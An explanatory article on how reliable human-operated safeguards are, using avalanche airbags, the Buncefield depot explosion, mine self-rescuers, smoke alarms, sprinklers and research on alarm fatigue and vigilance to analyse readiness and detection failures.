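# How reliable are safety mechanisms that people must operate and maintain?

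## What a human-operated safeguard is and how it can fail

A safeguard is equipment or a procedure that people put in place to prevent an accident or limit its harm. Some safeguards, such as flood walls, work without anyone's help. A human-operated safeguard gives no protection unless a person activates it, uses it correctly or maintains it, so its reliability depends on people as well as on the device. Examples include fire extinguishers, lifeboats, emergency stop buttons and miners' breathing sets. Approval prompts are another example. They let a person allow or refuse an action that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) is about to take.

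### Basic terms

Chemical engineers use the word "safeguard" broadly. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Analyzing Loss-Of-Containment Scenarios with Typical Preventive Safeguards* repeats an industry definition of a safeguard as "any device, system, or action" likely to interrupt the events leading to an accident or reduce its impact. By this definition, a worker who closes a valve by hand after an alarm counts as a safeguard, just as an automatic valve does.

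The operator activates or uses the safeguard when danger comes, and the maintainer inspects, tests and repairs it beforehand. A skier who packs and carries a rescue device does both jobs. In a factory, different people on different shifts usually do them.

A demand is an event that calls for the safeguard, such as a fire for an extinguisher. The probability of failure on demand is the fraction of demands on which the safeguard does not protect. If a hundred small fires break out within reach of an extinguisher and fifteen spread because the extinguisher was empty or nobody used it properly, the probability of failure on demand is 0.15.

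Calculating how often a safeguard fails requires knowing how many times it was needed as well as how many times it failed. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives an estimate that people's actions or omissions contribute to up to 80% of accidents. That figure is not a failure probability, because it leaves out every occasion on which people acted correctly and no accident followed.

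### Passive, automatic and human-operated safeguards

Engineers often classify safeguards by what has to happen when they are needed. GE's *Safeguards and IPLs*, a manual for risk-analysis software, divides them into passive, active and human, and gives each type within these classes a probability of failure on demand. A wall is passive because nothing has to move and nobody has to make a decision. A sprinkler is active, or automatic, because heat from the fire opens it. A breathing set is human-operated, since someone has to put it on.

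An automatic safeguard does not need an operator in an emergency, but people still have to maintain it. A sprinkler will release no water in a fire if somebody closed its supply valve for repairs and forgot to reopen it. Even a safeguard with no moving parts, such as a wall, needs occasional inspection.

The software multiplies the failure probabilities of separate safeguards against the same accident. Two safeguards that each fail on one demand in ten would then both fail on one in a hundred. This is correct only if the failures are independent. If the same operator has to work both safeguards, both fail when that operator faints, and the true figure is closer to one in ten.

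Occupational safety has a ranking that reflects the same concern. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has five levels in order of preference:

1. Elimination removes the hazard, for instance by no longer using a toxic chemical.
2. Substitution replaces it with something safer.
3. Engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, keep the hazard away from workers.
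4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation or limits on access.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as a respirator or a hard hat, goes on the worker's body.

The top three levels rank higher because they control exposure "without significant human interaction". The bottom two demand continuous effort from workers and supervisors, and protective equipment works only when people use it correctly and consistently. A breathing set is therefore at the bottom and a wall in the middle. However, these levels only loosely match the passive, automatic and human classes. An emergency stop button is an engineering control built into a machine, yet it does nothing until somebody presses it. CDC allows for this by saying that the best engineering controls need minimal user action and prevent users from interfering with them.

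The ranking is an order of preference that employers cannot always follow. Elimination and substitution are easiest while a process is still being designed. CDC also notes that protective equipment can look cheaper than an engineering control but cost more over the years, particularly when many workers need it every day.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

People fail in different ways, which need different remedies. In its guidance on human failure, HSE separates unintended errors from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. It divides errors into three types.

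A slip is an action the person did not intend, such as pressing the wrong button. A lapse is a forgotten step. Both happen during familiar work that no longer needs full concentration, so experienced people make them too. HSE considers that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, but better design can make them rarer and less harmful.

A mistake is a wrong decision carried out correctly. HPOG's *Human error and non compliance*, an oil-industry briefing note, describes a tanker driver who expects to load 4,500 litres of fuel into a compartment. The flow stops at 3,400 litres because the overfill protection has activated. Having checked beforehand that the compartment was empty, the driver concludes that the probe must be faulty, or perhaps the pump. Without a further check, the driver cannot know which explanation is right and may override the protection when the compartment is about to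 overflow. Training and good procedures help more with mistakes than with slips, because a person who makes a mistake lacks knowledge that someone could have supplied.

Violations are usually well-meant, and sabotage is rare. People take shortcuts to get a job done, often where a rule is unworkable or the equipment is badly designed. The best-known case of violations is the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986. Soviet investigators acknowledged that the operators had deliberately breached safety procedures many times, although specialists still dispute the causes of the explosion.

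An observer cannot always tell the type of failure from the act alone. *The effectiveness of avalanche airbags* (Darms and Zweifel, 2015) shows a photograph from Val Acletta in Switzerland of an avalanche airbag, a balloon that a skier carries in a backpack and inflates by pulling a handle, with the handle not attached. This was a lapse if the skier forgot to attach the handle, a violation if the skier left it off on purpose to avoid inflating the balloon by accident, and a mistake if the skier believed the airbag would work without it. A reminder on the backpack would help only if the skier had forgotten.

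Failures also differ in how soon they take effect. HSE calls those with immediate consequences "active failures", and they are usually made by drivers, control-room staff or machine operators. Latent failures are made by people who work far from the event in time and place, such as designers and managers, and can go unnoticed for years. The two often combine, as they did when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. Someone had failed to close the doors, and the company had no effective system for reporting whether they were shut.

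### The chain of conditions

A manufacturer can test how well a device works when a trained person uses it properly. How well it protects people in practice is a separate quantity, and almost always a smaller one. For a human-operated safeguard to do its job on a given demand, four conditions have to hold:

- the equipment is ready, meaning able to work at that moment;
- the operator notices the danger;
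- the operator decides to act and does so in time;
- the operator uses the equipment correctly.

HSE warns risk analysts not to assume that an operator will always be present, detect the problem and respond at once.

The probability that the safeguard operates is the product of four conditional probabilities:

P(operates) = P(ready) × P(notices, given ready) × P(acts in time, given ready and notices) × P(uses correctly, given all the earlier conditions)

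If a safeguard always protects when it operates, its probability of failure on demand is 1 minus this product. Each factor is "conditional" because it is calculated only from the demands on which the earlier conditions held. The third factor, for example, is the share of operators who act in time among those who have working equipment and have noticed the danger. The formula is therefore exact even when the conditions influence one another, as they do when a careless owner neglects both maintenance and practice.

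Moderate losses at each step compound. If each of the four factors is 0.95, their product is about 0.81, so a safeguard with no obvious weakness fails on nearly one demand in five. The safeguard also can't be more reliable than its lowest factor. If operators act in time on only half of the occasions, it will work at most half the time, even with perfect maintenance. The human factors are hard to quantify, and engineers have special methods for doing so.

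Even a safeguard that operates perfectly may only reduce the harm, as when an extinguisher slows a fire that is already too large to put out. A safeguard's expected benefit is therefore the probability that it operates multiplied by the reduction in harm when it does.

### A worked example: avalanche airbags

The avalanche airbag is one of the few safeguards with accident records good enough to fill in these terms. Most people who die in avalanches suffocate under the snow, and an airbag is meant to keep its wearer near the surface. *On the Effectiveness of Avalanche Balloon Packs* (Haegeli, Zweifel and colleagues, 2012) explains that the wearer pulls a ripcord to inflate one or two balloons with a total volume of roughly 150 litres. Larger grains tend to rise in a flowing mass of grains, and the balloons make the wearer behave like a larger grain.

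Haegeli, Falk and colleagues (2014), in *The effectiveness of avalanche airbags*, collected accidents from seven countries between 1994 and 2012 that involved at least one airbag user. They included only people who were seriously caught in avalanches big enough to bury a person. That left 245 accidents and 424 people: 246 with an inflated airbag, 61 with an airbag that did not inflate and 117 with none.

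To measure what an inflated airbag does, the researchers compared users with non-users and adjusted statistically for avalanche size and injuries. The airbag works by making critical burial less likely, which means burial with the head under the snow and breathing impaired. The adjusted risk of critical burial was 47% without an inflated airbag and 20% with one. About 44% of critically buried people died, against 3% of the others. Combining these figures gives the overall mortality:

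- without an inflated airbag: 0.47 × 0.44 + 0.53 × 0.03, or about 22%;
- with an inflated airbag: 0.20 × 0.44 + 0.80 × 0.03, or about 11%.

An inflated airbag therefore saves about 11 of every 100 people seriously caught. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4 to 18.

That is the performance of a device that has inflated. Of the 307 airbags in the data, 61 had not, a failure rate of 20%. Kurzeder (2014), in *How effective are avalanche airbags?*, notes that the cause was known in only 52 of these cases. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of airbags:

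| Cause of non-inflation | Share of known causes | Airbags | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User did not trigger the airbag | 60% | 31 | Noticing, acting in time or correct use |
| Device fault | 17% | 9 | Readiness |
| Maintenance error, such as a wrongly inserted gas cartridge | 12% | 6 | Readiness |
| Avalanche destroyed the airbag | 12% | 6 | None: the equipment did not survive |

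If the nine unexplained failures had the same mix of causes as the explained ones, about 94% of the airbags were ready, users triggered about 87% of those, and about 97% of the triggered airbags survived the slide. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 80%. The data don't show why users did not trigger the other 13% of ready airbags. A skier who never saw the avalanche, one who had no time and one who could not find the handle are all recorded as users who did not trigger the airbag, and many of them died and could not explain what happened.

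*What Is New in Altitude- and Cold-Related Illnesses of Travel*, a summary of medical guidelines, credits airbags with an 11% reduction in mortality. That figure applies to inflated airbags, but people often quote it without this condition. When 80% of airbags inflate, the benefit shrinks from 11 percentage points to about 9, and mortality among airbag wearers is about 13%.

If every user with a working airbag had triggered it, about 92% of the airbags would have inflated, for a benefit of about 10 points, or roughly one more survivor per hundred people seriously caught. This assumes that an airbag would have helped the people who failed to trigger it as much as it helped the rest, which may be too generous. On February 17, 2026, an avalanche near Castle Peak in California buried 13 skiers and guides and killed nine. SnowBrains' *Official Report on the Castle Peak, CA, Avalanche That Killed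 9* (2026) quotes the investigators' finding that several members of the group wore airbags and that nobody deployed one. Dale Atkins, a mountain rescuer interviewed by Stone (2026), thought that the victims probably saw nothing before the snow hit them, and that the airbags were unlikely to have worked so low on the slope anyway. Atkins was judging from the report, and at least one survivor did hear a shouted warning and dive behind a tree. Still, airbags may do little good in the slides that leave no time to pull a handle.

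Practice seems to matter. Darms and Zweifel, the second of whom also worked on the 2014 study, report a non-inflation rate of 5% for professionals, such as guides, and 14% for everyone else. Both figures are below the overall 20%, so they cannot cover all causes, and they probably include only cases where the user did not trigger the airbag. Training may explain the gap, but professionals may also choose different terrain or watch the slope more closely, and the comparison does not separate these explanations. Van Tilburg (2024), in *Should Avalanche Airbags Be Manditory?*, points out that repeated practice deployments are difficult with gas canisters, but easier and cheaper with electric fans.

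Accident records can make avalanche airbags look more effective than they are, because people report avalanches with airbags more often than others, especially minor ones that ended well. Kurzeder adds that manufacturers look for such cases to publicise. An earlier study of only 35 airbag users found that 97% survived, and one manufacturer advertised the figure. But according to the Utah Avalanche Center, about 90% of people caught in avalanches survive without an airbag.

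Haegeli and colleagues reduced this bias by basing their main comparison on the 66 accidents that involved both users and non-users. This left a smaller sample in which severe accidents were overrepresented. The 20% failure rate is still subject to the bias because it comes from all the recorded users. If successful deployments are more likely to be recorded than failures, the true rate is higher. Van Tilburg cites the same rate, 7 of 35, from the earlier study, but the two datasets overlap in country and years, so this confirms the rate less strongly than independent data would.

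A probability of failure on demand also leaves out how often demands occur. Darms and Zweifel calculate that an avalanche one step larger on the five-step size scale adds about as much danger as an inflated airbag removes. A skier who feels safer with an airbag and moves to slopes where larger avalanches run could lose the whole benefit, even if the airbag inflates every time.

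## Whether the equipment is ready when needed

People quickly notice faults in a device they use every day, such as an oven that stays cold. Fire pumps and breathing sets spend nearly all their time on standby, and a broken one usually looks the same as a working one. Engineers call this kind of fault a hidden failure. It goes unnoticed until somebody tests the device or needs it in an emergency. A proof test is a periodic test meant to find hidden failures before the device is needed.

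### Calculating unavailability

A device's average unavailability is the share of time it would not work if needed. If emergencies come at random moments, this is also the probability that the device is not ready in any given emergency, or 1 − P(ready) in the chain of conditions.

Suppose that a device fails at a constant rate of λ times a year and that technicians test it every T years. Suppose also that each test finds any fault and that the technicians repair it at once. The average unavailability then follows in three steps:

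1. The probability that the device fails during one interval is about λT, as long as λT is small.
2. The failure is equally likely to happen at any point in the interval, so on average it happens halfway through and lasts for the remaining T/2.
3. The expected dead time per interval is λT × T/2. Dividing by the length of the interval, T, gives λT/2.

A device that fails 0.02 times a year, or once in fifty years, and gets a yearly test is therefore unavailable 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01 of the time. (The exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), gives 0.0099.)

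Testing has costs of its own. The device may be out of service during the test, which adds τ/T if each test lasts τ years and the hazard is present meanwhile. A technician may also leave the device disabled afterwards. HSE's *Maintenance error* lists omitted steps, errors in returning equipment to service and safety features left disconnected among the common maintenance failures. If each test has a probability p of leaving the device disabled until the next one, the total is approximately:

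unavailability = λT/2 + τ/T + p

The last term does not depend on how often the device is tested, because doubling the number of tests gives technicians twice as many chances to leave it disabled, but each such error lasts half as long. The table uses the same failure rate of 0.02 a year, with an assumed p of 0.01 and four hours out of service per test.

| Time between tests | Hardware faults (λT/2) | Time under test (τ/T) | Left disabled (p) | Total |
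|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0100 | 0.0005 | 0.0100 | 0.0205 |
| 6 months | 0.0050 | 0.0009 | 0.0100 | 0.0159 |
| 11 weeks | 0.0021 | 0.0022 | 0.0100 | 0.0143 |
| 1 week | 0.0002 | 0.0238 | 0.0100 | 0.0340 |

With yearly tests, a technician error rate of one in a hundred doubles the unavailability. Testing twice as often halves only the part caused by hardware failures. The best interval for these numbers is about eleven weeks, and weekly tests are worse than yearly ones because they keep the device out of service for so much of the time. No schedule brings the total below 0.01 unless technicians make fewer errors or their errors are discovered sooner.

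The formula also assumes that a test finds every fault. If the test misses a tenth of them and the device stays in use for ten years, the missed faults add 0.1 × 0.02 × 10 / 2 = 0.01, as much as the hardware term under yearly testing.

### The Buncefield switch

The Buncefield oil depot, north of London, exploded on 11 December 2005 after technicians' tests had left a safety switch unable to work. The main account of the causes is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, through which HSE and the Environment Agency jointly regulate major industrial hazards in England and Wales.

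Tank 912 could hold 6 million litres of petrol and had two protections against overfilling. An automatic gauge displayed the fuel level in the control room and sounded alarms at three levels. An independent switch, set above the highest of these, was meant to sound a final alarm and shut the incoming pipelines. A floating deck inside the tank rose with the fuel. If the deck reached the switch, it would lift a weight, which would raise a magnet that triggered the shutdown.

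The high-level switch on Tank 912 had a three-position lever for testing it without overfilling the tank. With the lever horizontal, the switch worked normally. Raising the lever lifted the magnet, just as a rising deck would, and set off the alarm. The lower position was for tanks where the same model warned of a low level. On high-level switches, that position had no use and disabled the device.

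A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. Without it, a technician could leave the lever down, or it could drop by itself. TAV Engineering, the manufacturer, did not explain this to Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch in July 2004. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to stop tampering, and they left it off. Nobody on the depot's staff knew it was needed either. On TAV's earlier model the lever had rested in a notch, so the padlock had been little more than extra security. TAV removed the notch in a 1996 redesign but went on describing the padlock as a security feature.

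The proof tests could not reveal the problem. A technician who found the lever down would raise it, hear the alarm and record that the switch worked, then leave the lever unsecured again. In 2006 HSE warned other sites that a switch without its lock could appear to work in a test and still be inoperative in normal use (*Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites*, amended 2010). The formula above applies only if the next test corrects a disabled device. At Buncefield each test could disable the switch again, so p may have been close to 1.

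The gauge visibly stuck 14 times, about once a week, between 31 August 2005, when the tank came back into service after maintenance, and the night of the explosion. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. At other times they called Motherwell, whose technicians never properly identified the cause. Nobody entered the 14 failures in the depot's electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. Because each repair seemed to work, nobody investigated the pattern.

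On the evening of 10 December, petrol began flowing into Tank 912 from a pipeline that the depot's supervisors did not control. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck again. Its reading stayed below all three alarm levels while the tank filled, so the supervisors did not get the alarms they usually relied on to tell them when to act. The independent switch did not respond either. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37 and formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. It injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, in part because it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet.

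The control-room screen also had a red emergency stop button, which was supposed to close the valves on all the tanks. Nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors did not know this, and Motherwell had never tested it.

The two protections were separate devices, but their failures were not independent. The same contractor looked after both, and the COMAH Competent Authority found that the weakness of each increased the depot's reliance on the other. One supervisor had asked for a backup switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. Macleod (2025), in *Buncefield*, argues that the operating staff also distrusted the switch, even though maintenance tests indicated that it worked. If so, the staff's suspicion was better evidence of the switch's condition than the test results were.

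Known faults also went unrepaired for months. By early April 2004 the depot knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 had failed, but it kept using the tank without a working switch until the replacement arrived on 1 July. A busy neighbouring tank had no working switch for at least nine months. Three months without a working switch is an unavailability of 0.25 for that year, 25 times the hardware term in the worked example.

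### Closed valves at Three Mile Island

Maintenance probably disabled emergency equipment at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania too. On 28 March 1979 the main pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The emergency pumps started automatically, but no water got through because a valve was closed on each of the two supply lines. Staff had closed both valves for a test two days earlier, and investigators could not establish whether anyone had reopened them. An operator found them shut about eight minutes into the accident and opened them. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that this delay added to the confusion but did not significantly affect the outcome. However, when a test closes both lines, one forgotten step can disable both.

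### Mine self-rescuers and the limits of inspection

Some safeguards cannot be proof-tested because the test uses them up. One example is the CSE SR-100, a breathing set that American miners carried to escape smoke or gas. It produced oxygen from chemicals, but the reaction started slowly, so a small cylinder first released about 9 litres of oxygen. Inspectors could check a sealed unit for dents, heat exposure, moisture and damage to the chemical bed, but they could not tell whether the cylinder had leaked.

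*Loss of Start-Up Oxygen in CSE SR-100 Self-Contained Self-Rescuers* (Stein, Ahlers and Berry Ann, 2012) describes how an oxygen leak in these devices was discovered. In December 2009 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) reported that two units from its routine field testing had little or no starting oxygen. CSE, the manufacturer, then found the same fault in a newly assembled unit and stopped sales. When it rechecked cylinders that had already passed inspection, between 0.5% and 1% had lost oxygen. The gas was escaping through a threaded joint. CSE could not trace the fault to particular batches, so any of the roughly 70,000 units in the field might have it.

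NIOSH and the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) collected units from working mines and opened 500 that had passed every external check. Five lacked sufficient starting oxygen, and the agencies would have accepted the model only if three or fewer did. Two of the five were nearly empty, with 0.02 and 0.93 litres against required minimums of 6.0 and 7.4. The other three held between 62% and 81% of the minimum. The failed units looked no worse than the rest, and many sound ones were more worn.

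Five failures in 500 is a rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 2.3%. At that rate, about 700 of 70,000 units would be defective, though the data are consistent with 230 to 1,600. The sample was only partly random. Mine operators were reluctant to give up units that the law required them to keep, so 391 of the 500 came from two large companies that were already withdrawing the model. The failure rate was about 1% in both parts of the sample, which is somewhat reassuring, although the random part contained only one failure.

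Visible defects were more common than hidden ones. Of the 137 units the agencies collected in the random phase, 28 failed the external inspection, so miners should no longer have been relying on them. The researchers did not design the study to measure this rate, and a unit that fails inspection might still work. Even so, the 1% applies only to units in acceptable external condition.

US rules required mines to provide backup units. According to the study's protocol, if one unit in 100 fails, both units in a pair will fail one time in 10,000. This assumes that failures are independent, but two units in the same mine may have the same age, storage conditions and history of rough handling. If a second unit were ten times as likely to fail when the first had failed, both would fail one time in 1,000. Three of the five defective units date from June to August 2009, which could be due to a shared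 manufacturing cause or to the sample, which included many units from some production months. Changing units in smoke also takes skill.

CSE's instructions for the SR-100 included a manual start for units whose cylinder had failed. The trade magazine Coal Age reported that NIOSH considered this method a last resort, because it is harder to perform and the unit may take longer to produce enough oxygen. NIOSH and MSHA decided that mines had to phase out the SR-100.

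### Smoke alarms and sprinklers

Fire departments record whether alarms and sprinklers worked in real fires, so their data show how often these devices fail when needed. The SR-100 failed because of a faulty component, but household alarms usually fail because they have no power, and sprinklers because they have no water.

Chatham County's *Fall back, spring into fire safety*, a notice from a county fire service in Georgia, gives the latest national smoke alarm figures, which cover home fires from 2018 to 2022. In fires large enough to trigger an alarm, alarms wired to the mains operated in 94% of cases and battery-only alarms in 85%, so their probabilities of failure on demand were 0.06 and 0.15. The National Fire Protection Association's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* gives 94% and 81% for 2012 to 2016, so battery alarms have improved while wired ones have not. The power supply may not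 explain the whole gap between the two types, because homes with wired alarms may differ in other ways.

In both periods, missing or disconnected power was the most common reason for failure. NFPA's *Home Fire Deaths and Smoke Alarm Fact Sheet* gives an older but fuller breakdown, for 2005 to 2009. Of the alarms that failed, 50% had missing or disconnected batteries, 23% had dead batteries, 7% had lost mains power and only 3% were defective. The share with missing or disconnected batteries had fallen to 43% in 2012 to 2016, according to Safety+Health's *Nearly 60 percent of home fire deaths involve missing, malfunctioning smoke alarms*. Many residents disconnect alarms on purpose because of false alarms.

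*NFPA sprinkler statistics*, by Bieber, summarises an April 2024 NFPA report on fires from 2017 to 2021. Sprinklers operated in 92% of the fires large enough to activate them. Of the systems that did not operate, 61% had been turned off.

| Why the device did not operate | Smoke alarms, 2005–2009 | Sprinklers, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| No power, or system turned off | 80% | 61% |
| Manual intervention | not listed | 15% |
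| Lack of cleaning or maintenance | 4% | 9% |
| Defective or damaged parts | 3% | 9% |
| Wrong installation, placement or type | 3% | 6% |
| Other causes | 9% | none |

Of every 100 sprinkler systems, 8 failed to operate in a fire. About 5 of those failures occurred because someone had turned the system off, and fewer than one because of damaged components. Keeping every system turned on would therefore raise the operating rate from 92% to about 97%, while perfect components would barely change it. The records do not show why people had turned the systems off. The division between causes is approximate because firefighters, rather than sprinkler specialists, filled in the records.

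*U.S. Experience with Sprinklers and Other Fire Extinguish Equipment* (2014) reports that 7% of sprinkler systems failed to operate in fires from 1999 to 2002, and that two-thirds of the failed systems had been shut off before the fire. The failure rate in earlier statistics was 16%, but those statistics included fires outside the area the sprinklers covered, so part of the apparent improvement comes from the change in counting.

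Sprinklers can also activate and still not control the fire, which happened in about 3% of the cases where they activated. In nearly half of these, the water did not reach the fire. Bieber suggests that obstructions are a likely cause, and that a system can also become inadequate when the use of a room changes, for example when a hotel starts storing foam mattresses in a room meant for chairs. Testing the pumps and valves would not detect either problem.

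Fire records cover only homes that had fires. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024) tested 1,314 alarms in door-to-door visits to 985 homes. It estimated that 16% of households had no working alarm of either kind, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Only 1% of households had no alarm at all. The other 15% had alarms installed, but none that fully worked.

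Among households that believed all their alarms worked, 16% had at least one with a problem. The usual recommendation is to test alarms monthly, but a third of households never do, according to Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *NFPA highlights importance of working smoke alarms in U.S. homes* (2024). For these households, the test interval T is in effect the life of the alarm, unless the alarm warns them of a fault.

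### Remedies and their limits

An alarm that chirps when its battery is low reveals a failure that would otherwise be hidden, so its dead time depends on how quickly someone responds rather than on the test interval. In the worked example, if every fault triggered a warning and technicians repaired it within three days, the hardware term would fall from 0.01 to about 0.0002. Sprinkler valves can have a similar warning. Bieber, who works for VdS, a German fire-safety certifier, recommends electrical monitoring that signals when a system is out of service. VdS requires this monitoring, while other standards at most make it optional. Because so many of the sprinkler systems that failed had been turned off, it may be the most useful single improvement to sprinklers.

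A warning covers only the faults its designers anticipated, and somebody still has to act on it. Later versions of the Buncefield gauge could raise an alarm when the reading stayed still while fuel was flowing in. Such an alarm would probably have helped on the night of the explosion. But supervisors had already seen the gauge stick many times, and the depot had kept using it.

Designers can also make it impossible to leave equipment in its test position. After the explosion, TAV added a pin that stopped the lever from dropping below the horizontal, so the switch no longer depended on a technician remembering a padlock or knowing what it was for. The pin reduces p in the formula, which more frequent testing cannot do. It is cheap and fully prevents that one error, but it does nothing about a disconnected cable or a closed valve elsewhere in the system. HSE also had to publish its alert to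 tell owners of existing switches that the switches needed modifying.

Sampling in the field suits sealed or single-use devices, and it detects damage from years of carrying and storage that a factory test would miss. Its main limit is sample size. If a sample of n devices contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 devices without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The test uses up every single-use device in the sample. Sampling also estimates how many devices are defective without identifying which ones, so a miner could not tell from the SR-100 results whether a particular set would start.

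A site with two devices for the same purpose can have different people maintain them at different times. Suppose one technician services both devices on the same day, with a 1 in 100 chance of misunderstanding the procedure and leaving both disabled. If two technicians each serviced one device, with the same chance of error, and their errors were independent, the chance of both devices being disabled would fall to 1 in 10,000.

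Staggering the tests also helps with hardware faults, though much less. If both devices are tested on the same day, the chance that both have failed is highest just before the next test, and their average joint unavailability is (λT)²/3. Testing them half an interval apart lowers this to 5(λT)²/24. With λT at 0.02, that is a drop from 0.00013 to 0.00008. Both values are far below the 0.01 from a shared maintenance error, so nearly all the benefit of staggering depends on whether different people make different errors.

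Roche and Summers (2019), in *A Practical Approach to Preventing Systematic Error*, argue that there is no evidence that staggered testing or separate maintenance teams solve the problems technicians most often report, such as unclear responsibilities, poor procedures and outdated documents. Separate teams may make matters worse by adding complexity. Roche and Summers also rated Buncefield against 61 factors that affect maintenance and found the negative version of 28 of them, although they already knew the outcome when they made this assessment.

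Their objection fits Buncefield better than Three Mile Island. At Three Mile Island, testing the two water lines on different days would have prevented one forgotten step from closing both. But at Buncefield, a second Motherwell technician would probably have left the padlock off too, since nobody at the company appears to have known what it was for. Separate teams protect against individual slips and lapses, but not against a mistake that everyone learned from the same incomplete instructions.

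## Whether the operator notices the danger

The supervisors at Buncefield had no alarm to notice because a stuck gauge kept the displayed fuel level low. In other accidents there is a warning, but the operator overlooks it or mistakes it for something harmless. Psychologists analyse these failures with signal detection theory, which treats noticing a danger as a decision based on uncertain evidence.

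### Sensitivity and threshold

An airport screener checking X-ray images of bags can miss a weapon or raise a false alarm by stopping a harmless bag. The miss rate is the share of dangerous bags that the screener passes, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that the screener stops.

The rates of misses and false alarms both depend on the screener's sensitivity, the ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones, and threshold, how suspicious a bag must look before the screener stops it. Better training or a sharper image can raise sensitivity and reduce both errors. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

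In the standard model, every bag produces some amount of evidence on a single scale. Harmless bags average 0 and dangerous bags average d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and both vary around their average in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The larger d′ is, the less the two groups overlap. If the screener stops every bag whose evidence exceeds a threshold c, then:

miss rate = Φ(c − d′)

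false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Suppose one screener is perceptive, with a d′ of 3 and a threshold of 1.72. Another is less perceptive but more cautious, with a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold of 0.22. Both miss 10% of weapons, but the perceptive screener stops 4% of harmless bags and the cautious one stops 41%. If a long queue led the cautious screener to adopt the other's threshold, they would miss 59% of weapons.

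A high miss rate can also have more than one cause. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on monitoring tasks, people can fail to report a signal because they cannot distinguish it from the background or because they are reluctant to respond. A clearer display helps with the first problem, while the second may need different instructions or a smaller penalty for false alarms.

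### Why people ignore accurate alarms

An alarm can be accurate by ordinary standards and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds. Suppose an alarm catches 95% of real events and sounds on 1% of harmless checks, and 1 check in 10,000 involves a real event. In a million checks, the alarm sounds for 95 of the 100 real events and for 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless checks, so about 1 alarm in 106 is correct.

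The table shows how this figure changes with different assumptions.

| Assumption | Real alarms per million checks | False alarms per million checks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| Alarm catches every real event | 100 | 9,999 | 1 in 101 |
| False alarm rate of 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| Real events ten times as common | 950 | 9,990 | 1 in 12 |
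| Second, independent check of each alarm, with the original error rates | 90 | 100 | 1 in 2 |

Making the alarm catch every event barely helps, because almost all the alarms come from the far more numerous checks made when there is no danger. A second check helps most, but it misses another 5 real events, and it works this well only if the two checks make unrelated errors.

If each alarm in the original example takes ten minutes to investigate, the operator spends nearly 18 hours on alarms for every real event found. That is worthwhile if the event is an explosion, but if it is a minor fault that someone will find the next morning anyway, ignoring the alarm is reasonable. An operator with other urgent work may also assume that any given alarm is false, and will be right 105 times out of 106. But an operator who responds to a random tenth of the alarms will miss about 90% of real events,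 even though the alarm misses only 5%. The same arithmetic applies whenever most warnings are about something harmless, including approval prompts from an AI agent.

Hospital monitors can sound many alarms that require no action. In *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide and colleagues (2017) filmed 551 hours of care by 38 nurses for 100 children. The monitors sounded 11,745 alarms, of which 50, or about 1 in 235, required action. When a nurse was outside the room, the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes.

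The nurses responded faster when an alarm was more likely to be real, or would be more serious if real, as the base-rate argument predicts. Their median response time to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm was 1.2 minutes, and they responded about twice as fast to children who had already had an alarm that needed action. Response times grew by about 15% with each hour of the shift. The study was observational, so it does not prove that false alarms caused the delays. Nurses with many alarms may also have had more work.

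### Vigilance over time

Long watches make people miss signals even when watching is their only task. During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes Mackworth's "Clock Test", in which a 6-inch pointer moved one step around a blank white face every second. Participants had to report when the pointer skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or on about one move in a hundred. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between.

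*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour of a two-hour session, then declined more slowly. A half-hour break restored performance completely. In another condition, a telephone message after an hour encouraged participants to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. Telling participants in advance that signals would be more frequent while an aircraft was in a "danger zone" had no effect.

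The decline in detection during a watch is one of the most widely repeated findings in the field, but its size is less certain. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies that used simple visual signals. For stationary signals, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed partly to tired eyes. Many of the experiments gave people little practice and did not measure how well they detected the signal beforehand, so it was hard to tell how much of the poor performance the watch caused.

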